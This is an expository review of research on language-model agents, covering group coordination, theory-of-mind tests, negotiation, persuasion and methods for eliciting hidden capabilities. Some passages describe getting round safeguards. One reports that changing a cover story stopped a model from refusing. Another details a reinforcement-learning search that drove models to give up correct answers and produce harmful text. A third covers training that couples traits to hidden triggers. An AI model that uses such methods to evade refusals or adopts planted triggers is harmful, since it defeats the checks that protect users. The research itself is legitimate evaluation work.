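If there is no effect and the test is well calibrated, this total for 600 games should be about 1,200, with a standard deviation of about 49. If every game had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant, but each would add −2 ln 0.2 ≈ 3.22. The total would then be about 1,930, some 15 standard deviations above the expected total. Many slight departures in the same direction can therefore add up to overwhelming evidence that the real games differ in some way from the shuffled data.

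The few significant games are unlikely to explain the result by themselves. There were about 21 of them, and with 200 shuffles the smallest p-value that a standard calculation can give is about 0.005. If all 21 had that value and the rest were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the total would still be about 1,200. (Some programs record a p-value of exactly zero when no shuffled game matches the real one. A single zero makes Fisher's total infinite, so anyone using this method should check for them.)

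The combined result supports the claim that, across the whole collection of games, real groups tended to score higher than their shuffled versions. It can't show that any particular group coordinated. An engineer usually can't tell clearly from this score whether one team of agents is working together.

About 3.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's games had a p-value below 0.05, nearly the same share as for GPT-4.1, but its combined p-value was 1.000. Most of its p-values must have been high, meaning that the real games tended to score lower than the shuffled ones. With a well-calibrated test, a combined value so close to 1 would be as surprising as one close to 0. The real games probably scored lower because the agents mostly moved up and down together, and the score penalises information that agents share.

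### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The combined p-values here pool all three conditions.

| Model | Success: plain | Persona | Theory of mind | Combined p, whole minus parts | Combined p, three agents' information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 | below 0.001 |
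| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 | 1.000 |

All four models showed significant synergy between pairs in a combined test, and Riedl concludes that the capacity for emergence is robust in the stronger ones. Results for the whole group varied much more. Qwen3 showed no sign of the joint predictive information that distinguished GPT-4.1's theory-of-mind groups, while Llama 3.1 8B did show it, even though its groups nearly always lost. When agents all swing together, the group's next error is easy to predict, so predictability can indicate failure as well as coordination.

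Personas alone did at least as well as personas with the theory-of-mind instruction in three of the four models. Qwen3 often got stuck reasoning about what the others might be doing, so Riedl had to add a line telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept re-evaluating. That line could make a group's guesses more stable, so Qwen3's results aren't directly comparable with the other models'.

### The missing condition

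Riedl's experiment gave the theory-of-mind instruction only to groups that also had personas, so it can show what the instruction adds to personas but not whether it works without them. The instruction also combines several requests, including to think step by step, to consider other agents' guesses and to complement them. A fuller design would test the instruction with and without personas, and would test the request to consider other agents separately from the request to complement them.

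The closest existing evidence is in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026). They used the same kind of game, matched to earlier experiments with people, and sometimes told the players how far off the total was. In one test, they told agents without personas to develop consistent roles and adjust to the group's behaviour. This didn't systematically help, and most models took longer to win. But these groups had only two or three agents, so the instruction might matter more in a group of ten.

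Maini and colleagues also used a much simpler measure of coordination, which was how often players changed their number. In groups of 10 to 17, 19% of human players kept the same number for an entire game when they knew the size of the error. This makes the total easier to control because fewer people adjust at once. No model agent did this. When told the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it in the next round on average, while model groups corrected about 139% and overshot.

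With only "too high" or "too low" as feedback, groups of two or three DeepSeek-V3.1 agents needed 6.7 rounds on average, compared with 9.3 for people. The models could do as well as people or better while changing their numbers far more often, a difference that success rates would not have shown. Mixing different models in one group made the agents more varied but didn't improve results, which is further evidence that differentiation alone isn't enough.

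Maini and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its number more often. Groups whose agents sometimes kept their numbers often won more games than groups whose agents nearly always changed or nearly always kept them. This is more direct evidence about what helps than Riedl's mediation analysis, because the researchers changed the behaviour itself, but it comes from a small number of games with one model.

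### Should claims of emergence depend on synergy?

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers use words such as "synergy" so loosely that nobody can compare or dispute their claims. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. Experiments could then refute claims of emergence.

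Riedl and Rosas agree that researchers should keep using simpler measures, but say that most of them mix synergy with redundancy, and that the decomposition clarifies what each one captures. This is a reasonable reason to use these terms, because a group that outperforms its best member may have combined different pieces of information or averaged out errors.

It is a less convincing defence of any particular number, because specialists disagree about how to measure redundancy. Suppose there are two fair bits and an outcome that is 1 only if both are 1. Each bit alone gives about 0.31 bits of information about the outcome, and both together give 0.81. A common rule sets redundancy to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas apply another measure to the same example, counting only what someone could disclose about the outcome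 without revealing either bit, and get 0.31 bits of synergy. They acknowledge that no measure is best for every purpose and that some desirable properties are incompatible. They recommend checking each result with a second measure that could give a different answer.

The definition also excludes some patterns that this field usually calls emergent. Once all the agents in a naming game have settled on one name, each agent's choice is certain, so the choices carry no information, synergistic or otherwise. Yet the convention arose from local interactions without an instruction to produce it. A researcher might find synergy while the agents were still converging, but it would be odd not to call the convention itself emergent.

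Synergy can also come from the rules of an experiment. Two agents tossing coins in separate rooms have 1 bit of synergy about whether their coins match, only because the experiment compares them. Riedl's tests avoid this simple case by predicting the next round instead of the current one, but his agents still share feedback. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in a group's behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. They recommend supporting claims about mechanisms with interventions, such as removing a component or changing a prompt at random.

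Their reporting guidelines are useful even to someone who rejects the definition. Under these guidelines, researchers should state what counts as a part, which outcome they are predicting and over what interval, and try at least one alternative for each. They should also state what shuffling their data preserves and destroys, and test their software on small systems with known answers, such as exclusive-or and copying, before trusting it on language models.

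## Testing whether an agent understands its partner

Agents can coordinate, bargain politely and reach agreement without representing what their partner believes or wants. To show whether they do represent it, a test needs a latent ground truth, which is a hidden fact about the partner that the experimenter has set and can score answers against. False-belief stories, like the one in which Liam doesn't see Owen move the radish, are the simplest way to get one.

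### Small changes that broke earlier models

Besides moved-object stories like the one about the radish, psychologists use stories in which a container's label doesn't match its contents. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a well-known study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved 75% of tasks of these two kinds, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the tests don't measure it.

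In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) gave GPT-3.5 slightly altered versions of Kosinski's stories. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Each of the changes below removes her reason to believe this.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
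|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out, and both men later come back into the room. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was still in the basket, even though he had moved it himself.

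Ullman argues that such failures should count more than the average score. A machine that gets 100 simple multiplications right but fails at 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers, and nobody would say it is 99% able to multiply. Shapira and colleagues also found that models failed on altered stories across a wide range of tasks, and suggested that the models relied on shallow rules of thumb, according to Hu and colleagues.

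A failure may have a narrower cause, however. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-bag story step by step and found that models often missed the common-sense point that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that spelling out such implications removes many of the errors. A model that needs this help may still be able to work out what Sam believes once told what she has seen.

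### How newer models do

Ullman's stories have been online since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn therefore wrote two new stories for each of seven of his changes. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 Mini, all of which reasoned before answering. The models got most of the mislabelled-container stories right, along with those in which one character tells another about the move.

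The models still did badly on two versions of the moved-object stories, one with transparent containers and one with the object on top of the containers, where the returning character could see it at once. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent-container version, and every other score was zero. When a flower had moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered "chest".

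De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find these stories easy because they picture the scene, which models can't do. This can't fully explain the results, because the same models nearly always succeeded when the mislabelled container was transparent. In Ullman's original, the transparent-bag story adds "so you can see what is inside", while the transparent-box story leaves the reader to infer it. A similar difference in the new stories might explain the results. The expected answer is also debatable, since a person might head for the chest out of habit before noticing the flower. Testing people on the same stories would help settle this, especially as adults sometimes fail altered versions too.

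Reasoning models can also make the opposite mistake and treat characters as ignorant when they aren't. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from Kim and colleagues on a reworded version of ToMi, where OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. As with SimToM, a false-belief score means little without the matching true-belief score.

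A good set of stories therefore varies several things at once. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 12 scenarios, each in 16 versions that vary what the character sees, how the question is asked, and which location the story mentions first and last. The researchers also checked that the scenarios did not appear in the training data of the OLMo models they studied. People answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly, so a model doesn't need a perfect score to match them.

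*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that scores on harder stories rose substantially when a separate program kept track of the events. Low scores on long stories may therefore mostly reflect trouble following the plot.

### Negotiating with hidden priorities

In these stories the model only observes, and its answer has no consequences. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a live interaction in which questions about the other party's state of mind still had exact answers. They had models from two families negotiate job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues, with five possible outcomes per issue. Each side had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth to it, and a minimum total below which it should walk away.

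| Issues | How the two sides' interests compare |
|---|---|
| Two tradable issues | The sides value them differently, so both can gain by swapping concessions |
| One opposed issue | It matters equally to both, and they want opposite outcomes |
| One shared issue | Both want the same outcome |
| One minor issue | It matters little to either |

There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals, few enough for a computer to check them all. A deal is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other deal would give one side more points without giving the other fewer.

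The 160 negotiations came from 40 scenarios. Each scenario ran with the two models in either seat, and with agents told to be honest about their priorities or allowed to misrepresent them. The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of cases, after about six turns on average. To judge the deals, Li and colleagues compared them with packages drawn at random from those that both sides would accept:

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable packages |
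|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best outcome for both on the shared issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |

The agents lost slightly less value than random packages would have, but the differences on the other two measures were well within chance. Permission to mislead had little effect. Agents lost 19.5% of the joint value when told to be honest and 21.6% otherwise.

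Efficiency is a strict standard that only about one in 90 acceptable packages meets. The shared issue is a better test of understanding, because the agents only had to notice that they wanted the same thing. People often miss this too and assume a conflict. Even so, a bad deal is only indirect evidence about understanding, because an agent might know exactly what its partner wants and still bargain badly.

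### Changing one thing at a time

To measure understanding more directly, Li and colleagues gave a model fixed transcripts of the negotiations and asked it about the partner's priorities. They used nine versions of the questions for each side of the 160 negotiations, or 2,880 in total. Eight versions asked what the partner wanted. The offers were identical in all eight, so a model relying only on the offers should give the same answer each time. Guessing would identify the partner's top priority 20% of the time.

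| Version | Partner's top priority correct |
|---|---|
| The reader is the negotiator | 51.2% |
| The reader is an outsider with its own interests | 53.8% |
| The outsider's payoffs match the partner's | 66.6% |
| The outsider's payoffs are opposed to the partner's | 51.6% |
| The partner's messages sound assertive | 52.5% |
| The partner's messages sound accommodating | 47.2% |
| The partner is described as senior | 52.8% |
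| The partner is described as junior | 52.8% |

The two versions that changed only the outsider's payoffs test for egocentric projection, the attribution of one's own preferences to someone else. Li and colleagues used an outsider because giving a negotiator new payoffs would have made that negotiator's past offers look strange. Changing the outsider's payoffs shifted accuracy by 15 points, about three times as much as changing the tone did. Calling the partner senior or junior had no effect on accuracy about the top priority, though the reader assumed that a senior partner would hold out for slightly more.

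An example with two issues shows how a reader that projects can look perceptive. Suppose a job candidate cares mostly about salary, which is worth 70 points to her, while remote work is worth 30. During the negotiation she offers to give up remote days for more pay. Two readers then say what matters most to her:

| | Reader's own points: salary 70, remote work 30 | Reader's own points: salary 30, remote work 70 |
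|---|---|---|
| **A reader that uses the transcript** | Salary (right) | Salary (right) |
| **A reader that projects** | Salary (right) | Remote work (wrong) |

If the reader and the candidate shared a priority in 80% of the test cases, the reader could score 80% by always guessing its own priority, without using the transcript.

A real reader may do some of both. Suppose it projects in a share p of cases, and otherwise relies on the transcript and is right with probability q. Its accuracy is then

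- p + (1 − p)q when its payoffs match the partner's
- (1 − p)q when they are opposed

The difference between the two is p. On this simple model, the drop from 66.6% to 51.6% means the reader projected in 15% of cases and was right in about 61% of the others. The model also predicts that the negotiators, whose own top priority always differed from their partner's, would score about 51.6%, and they scored 51.2%. So projection accounts for only a small share of the reader's answers, but a test whose characters mostly want the same things would still overstate the reader's ability. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting accuracy separately for partners with similar and opposed preferences.

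Projection is sometimes reasonable. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) argues that a machine with no evidence about someone should start by simulating them with its own thinking, but here the transcript did provide evidence. The reader's average confidence was also nearly the same when it was wrong (0.520) as when it was right (0.537), so it was little help in identifying bad guesses.

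The reader may also have just copied numbers from its prompt. An experimenter could test this by including the same table but saying it belongs to a stranger. If the answers shift just as much, the reader isn't treating the preferences as its own.

A model that avoids one egocentric error may still make another. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 showed no sign of assuming that a character knew where an object really was, while GPT-4o's answers were much less consistent. That test concerns knowledge, so a model could pass it and still assume that its partner shares its preferences.

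### One reader for every question

The negotiators came from two families of models, but a single model answered all 2,880 questions. It projected by 13.8 to 17.5 points, regardless of which family wrote the transcript or which side of the negotiation it read from. A different model answering the questions might project more or less.

Using a single reader also weakens Li and colleagues' most striking claim, that agents keep track of the conversation much better than of their partner's mind. In the ninth version, the reader had to state what its partner believed about the reader's own top priority. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. But the same model also supplied the partner's reported belief, from the same transcript, so the reader only had to predict its own answer in the partner's place. Using a different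 model for each side would test the claim better.

For a similar reason, it isn't surprising that negotiators did no better than outsiders. A "negotiator" reading the transcript has no other memory of the negotiation.

A model may also answer these questions one way and act another, whereas the deals show what the agents did. Pairs with above-average accuracy about each other found the best outcome on the shared issue in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8% for the rest. This is consistent with understanding helping, but the researchers measured accuracy only after the negotiation, and a clearer conversation could have improved both accuracy and the deal. To test for cause and effect, they could show some agents part of their partner's table before the negotiation starts.

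### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Researchers can look inside a model instead of relying on reports. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They studied its 1,920 attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of a text to the point where the model is producing the next word.

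They used three tasks with the same structure:

| Task | The record goes out of date | The record stays current |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck and leaves, then Bob moves it | Alice sees Bob move the truck |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it | Someone photographs it after the move |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, which keeps its old values when `a` changes | `b = a` makes a second name for the same list, so `b` changes too |

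For each head, the researchers ran the model on two versions of a prompt, copied the head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. One group of heads, in the middle layers, responded to whether the record was out of date. Another group, mostly in later layers, retrieved the old or the current answer.

The middle-layer heads were largely the same in all three tasks. The pattern of effects across heads for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. Sahin and colleagues then took the average difference between outdated and current photographs in 22 of these heads and added it to the model's activity while it read belief stories. This shifted the answers towards the old location slightly more than the difference taken from belief stories did (23.2 against 20.9, measured in the model's raw scores for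 each answer). The difference taken from code shifted them by 15.6.

The signal transferred less well in other directions. On the code task, the signals from the belief and photograph tasks had only 36% and 39% of the effect of the code task's own signal. The tasks therefore share a mechanism, but it doesn't account for everything the model does in each one.

This is good evidence against the idea that Qwen had only memorised stories about Sally and her marble, because Python code has no characters or plot. But the study used only three story templates and one code template, with a single change of belief each time. It also doesn't rule out other heads that deal specifically with beliefs. Sahin and colleagues note that models do much worse on more varied stories. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on stories that another team had found by searching for difficult ones.

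### Does a general mechanism count?

One could argue that a mechanism that works equally well for photographs isn't a theory of mind. In people, the brain's right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which many researchers take as evidence of a mechanism specialised for reasoning about minds. If theory of mind means having such a mechanism, Qwen's shared heads are no evidence of it.

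Cuzzolin describes two accounts of how people do it besides specialisation: simulation theory, on which SimToM is based, and the view that people apply something like a scientific theory of behaviour. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) describes a mechanism that isn't tied to any subject matter and infers beliefs by building small candidate models of a situation.

Hu and colleagues sort the disagreement into two positions. Some researchers say that a model has theory of mind if it gives the same answers as people, whatever the mechanism. Others require the model to reach those answers by the same computation as people, so they first need to know what that computation is.

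A general mechanism for keeping outdated records apart from current facts seems to be a reasonable part of a theory of mind, because representing a false belief requires it. But a theory of mind must also account for what people want, what they infer and how their beliefs change when someone tells them something, none of which applies to a photograph. Qwen's success on the belief stories is therefore evidence that it can keep track of outdated records, and the same may be true of other models that pass simple false-belief tests. An experimenter can check by adding a photograph version of each story. If a model does equally well on both versions, its score is not evidence of an ability specific to minds.

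### Changing beliefs through action

Someone who understands how beliefs form should also be able to change them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making a character called Liam believe that a clock is in a cupboard when it isn't. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but couldn't talk to them. One solution is to put the clock in the cupboard while Liam is watching, send him out of the room and then move the clock. Some goals were nested, such as giving Ava a false belief about what Liam believes.

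For every task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already been achieved and asked the model questions about it. The model had to answer all of them correctly to pass. These are the pass rates on the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
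| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

The first four models performed similarly when they answered questions, but GPT-5 was far better at acting. It completed 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may help them with tasks that require action.

GPT-5 also outperformed the 40 people who took part, though its success varied more between settings such as a hotel and a military base. The comparison is rough because people dragged objects around a screen while the models worked in text. The characters were also very simple. They went wherever the model sent them and believed whatever they had last seen, so a model could succeed by tracking who was in the room when something moved. Like the photograph task, this requires keeping outdated records separate from the facts, but it also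 requires planning.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a persuader could take into account what its target knew and valued. The persuader had to get the target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The target lacked four of the nine facts. Revealing two of these would make it choose the persuader's proposal, but revealing all four would make it choose a different one. The target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully and ignored rhetoric. In one condition the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other it had to ask.

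| Persuader | Target's mind visible | Target's mind hidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

Revealing facts at random would succeed less than 10% of the time. When the target's mind was hidden, o3 revealed about five facts per game, while people asked more questions first and revealed two or three. Moore and colleagues think that o3 can match facts to preferences when it has both, but doesn't treat the target as someone it needs to learn about. They say poor planning or the target's unhelpful manner might also explain the result. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) distinguishes some of these explanations by separately scoring a model's grasp of events, its inferences about beliefs and its decisions. It finds that a model can infer beliefs well and still plan poorly.

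When people played the target, o3 persuaded them 51% of the time even when their knowledge and values were hidden from it, compared with 34% for human persuaders. The human targets had been given values to act on, but unlike the programmed target, they could volunteer information and respond to rhetoric. An agent can therefore be persuasive without showing that it understands its target, so a test of understanding needs a target that only the right facts will persuade.

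## Deciding whether a failure shows inability

OpenAI's o3 did badly in the persuasion game when its target's mental state was hidden, but that doesn't prove it can't work out what someone needs to hear. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability. They say researchers often question a model's good scores but rarely its bad ones.

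People had outperformed language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

### Six possible causes

Suppose a model plays the Battle of the Sexes against a partner who alternates between J and F, and always chooses J itself. Before concluding that the model can't take turns, an experimenter should look for simpler explanations.

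The model may have misunderstood the rules. A short quiz on the payoffs, like the one Fontana and colleagues used, will usually reveal this.

The answer format may have caused the failure. A harness that records the first capital J or F in a reply will record "For this round I choose J" as F. Someone should read a sample of the raw replies and count the ones the harness couldn't parse.

The harness may have lost the history. If the prompt shows only the last round, the model can't distinguish a partner who alternates from one who always plays the same letter. Printing the full prompt from a late round is an easy check. (Memory design also made a large difference in the experiments on invented codes.)

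The model may have failed because it had too little room to reason, for example if it had to answer with one letter. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence saying that someone needed larger jars for some glow sticks because "the ___ were too big". With the same prompt, it favoured "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more. But more reasoning lowered some models' scores on belief tests, so it is worth trying less reasoning as well as more.

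A model may fail a task because training gave it a habit of answering some other way, such as refusing. One test for this is to change the cover story, and that alone stopped Claude 3.5 Sonnet from refusing to write aggressive strategies. Another is to use a base model, which has been trained only to continue text, not to act as an assistant.

Finally, the prompt may be poor. It may state a goal that doesn't call for the behaviour, or bury an important rule. Asking several people to write the prompt independently makes the result depend less on one person's skill.

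It isn't always clear which obstacles are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Models do well on puzzles that involve continuing a pattern of letters, but worse when the alphabet is scrambled. Critics took this as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without running code. The same dispute could arise over whether keeping track of who is in the room is part of theory of mind. Experimenters should decide before the test which skills count as part of the ability, because otherwise any failure is easy to excuse.

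### Testing without asking for an answer

Psychologists use the term "task demand" for a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, an easier and a harder version of four kinds of task. In the harder grammar task, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct. In the easier one, they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. For analogies, the model had to write the answer in the harder version, but only had to give the right option a higher probability than the others in the easier one.

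Models generally did better on the easier versions, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This effect of size was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for trick questions. One model also showed abilities earlier in its training when tested on the easier versions.

Guessing may explain part of the gap for analogies. A model with no ability will sometimes favour the right option from a list, but will hardly ever write the right digits. The trick questions show how a list of options can overstate ability. Small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting wrong one, but they preferred other, stranger answers to both. The grammar result avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% in either version, although the effect was only just significant (p = 0.046).

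None of these tasks was social, but *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* applies the same method to false-belief stories. The model reads a story up to a final phrase such as "goes to get the book from the" or "thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two locations. Van Duijn and colleagues cite this work to show that a base model may have a competence that it can't express in the required answer format. These are the percentages of correct answers for the base versions of OLMo 2:

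| Parameters | "Goes to get": false belief | "Goes to get": true belief | "Thinks": false belief | "Thinks": true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 77 | 29 | 75 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 100 | 56 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 90 | 94 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 75 | 98 | 35 |

A researcher who tested the 7-billion model only with "goes to get" would report that it failed 96% of the false-belief items, while one who used only "thinks" would report 44%. A model that ignored what the character saw would name the original location equally often in both kinds of story, so its true-belief and false-belief scores would add up to 100. The 32-billion model's scores add up to 158 with "goes to get" and 133 with "thinks", so "goes to get" gives better evidence of competence even though the false-belief score is lower with that wording. The 1-billion model's scores add up to 102 and 104, so its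 probabilities show almost no sign of competence.

The likely explanation is that people often say "Alex thinks the shop is open" when they suspect Alex is wrong, so "thinks" hints at a mistake. Training models to follow instructions reduced the effect of the wording, but training them to reason increased it.

Some models still fail when researchers read their probabilities instead of asking them a question. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used the same stories with 41 open-weight models, and only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. The best scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Failing this test is stronger evidence of inability than failing to answer a question, because the model didn't have to interpret a question or follow a format. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial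 models don't provide.

### When help supplies the answer

An experimenter who keeps adding hints may write the solution into the prompt, as SimToM's rules about leaving a room partly did. Worked examples can also give away the answer. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of models on physics data, includes examples so that scores depend less on the tester's skill. In early trials, models sometimes copied an answer from the examples, so the researchers made sure that no example had the same answer as the real question. In the Battle of the Sexes, an example in which two players alternate would reveal the strategy. An example from an unrelated game could show the format without revealing it.

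Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task, raises the same problem in a sharper form. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can have the same score before training, and both can improve afterwards. They propose measuring how much the model had to learn:

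excess description length = Σ ℓ_i − n · L

Here ℓ_i measures how badly the model predicted the right answer to training example i before learning from it, n is the number of training examples, and L is the trained model's average error on new examples, measured the same way.

Suppose two models train on 100 yes-or-no questions. Each starts by guessing, which adds 1 bit to its total per question, and ends up always right, so L is 0. One model stops guessing after 3 questions, for a total of 3 bits, and the other after 60, for a total of 60 bits. The first model probably had most of the ability already, while the second had to learn it. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has the ability, a few bits in a single example can often bring out a large share of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to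 100 randomly chosen parameters can close as much as half of a performance gap.

Quick learning doesn't prove that a model already had the ability. One example may be enough to teach a simple rule, such as "take turns", and some early improvement may come from learning the answer format. Quick learning is better evidence when the ability is complex, such as inferring a negotiator's priorities from a conversation.

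### Searching for a prompt automatically

A program can try far more prompts than a person. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a small model play the user in conversations with a target model. The small model wrote a message, the target replied, and an automatic check decided whether the target had shown the behaviour. Reinforcement learning then made the small model more likely to write the kinds of message that had succeeded. The search took a few thousand exchanges with the target.

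These are the average success rates over five target models, with the better of two versions of the search counted for each:

| Behaviour | Fixed tests | Small model before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 4% | 2% | 45% |
| Ignoring a preference the user stated earlier | 25% | 8% | 19% |
| Producing harmful text | Not used | 4% | 77% |

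Huang and colleagues say that fixed tests found few or no failures. This holds for the task about correct answers, where the fixed tests found none in three of the five models. But in the task about preferences, the fixed tests found more failures than the search did in three models, though these figures are rough because the task had only 20 conversations.

A successful search doesn't show what a model tends to do. In one published example, the simulated user named the wrong tennis champion and told the target to apologise and admit it was wrong. The target wrote "I made a mistake", the phrase the check tested for, and gave the wrong champion's name. The demand for an apology is a steering instruction, so the 45% measures how often the search could trigger this behaviour, not how often it would occur in ordinary conversations.

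A researcher could use a similar search to look for a prompt that gets agents to take turns. They would need to reject any prompt that asks for turn-taking and test the best remaining one on games not used in the search. In the task about correct answers, Huang and colleagues trained and scored their search on the same 73 questions, although a search trained on only one of those questions still succeeded about 30% of the time on average.

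### Giving the same prompt to an untrained control

If a prompt does bring out a behaviour, the prompt may have supplied it or the model may have learned it in training. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, separated these explanations by controlling what a model had learned. They trained it on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictitious character. Each character had two unrelated traits. One, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. Another loved owls and acacia trees, and a third studied quantum mechanics to conquer humanity.

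They then wrote system prompts that asked for one trait and didn't mention the other, and gave the same prompts to a copy of the model that hadn't read the documents. This is how often each model showed the trait that the prompt didn't mention:

| | Without the special prompt | With the prompt for the other trait |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the documents | 0% | 45% to 56%, depending on the character |
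| Not trained on them | 0% | 0% |

Neither the prompt nor the training produced the second trait on its own. The trained model had learned to associate the two traits, and the prompt triggered that association. A stricter control would train the second model on documents that give the two traits to different characters, so that the models differed only in whether their training documents gave both traits to the same character.

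This design could help with the dispute about data leakage in the naming game. Researchers could invent a game, train one of two copies of a model on documents describing how groups supposedly play it, and give both the same neutral prompt. If only the trained copy played as described, the behaviour would have come from the documents.

### What zero cases in 60 trials means

Hahm and colleagues' trained model showed the second trait in none of 100 responses without the special prompt, which might have suggested that it hadn't learned the trait. A null result like this puts a limit on how common a behaviour is. Suppose a model never offers a compromise in 60 negotiations. If it offered one with probability p each time, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

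p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 trials.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 60 trials were ten rounds in each of six games, and the rounds within a game always went the same way, there would be only six independent trials, and the limit would be 39%. Sixty runs with the randomness turned off may amount to a single trial. The calculation also assumes that the check for the behaviour never misses it. If the check catches only 80% of real compromises, the limit rises from 4.9% to 6.1%.

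The upper limit on the success rate applies only to the prompt and setting that the researcher used. Hahm and colleagues' 0 out of 100 would put the rate below about 3%, but a different prompt raised it to around 50%. When each trial uses a randomly chosen wording, the limit applies to the average rate across those wordings, but one of them might still work very well. If one wording in 60 always produced a compromise, 60 random draws would miss it 36% of the time.

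### How much effort is enough

To claim that a model rarely compromises under neutral prompts, a researcher only needs to run enough trials with several wordings. To claim that it can't compromise, the researcher has to try harder to get it to do so, and the way the model fails suggests what to try next.

More prompting makes sense if the replies show confusion about the rules or if the researcher has tried only a few wordings. Worked examples are better if the model understands the situation but not what kind of answer to give, or if it is being compared with people who had practice. Fine-tuning makes sense if a trained habit seems to be blocking the behaviour, or if a wrong claim of inability would have serious consequences. After fine-tuning, the researcher should test the model on new situations and check how much it had to learn.

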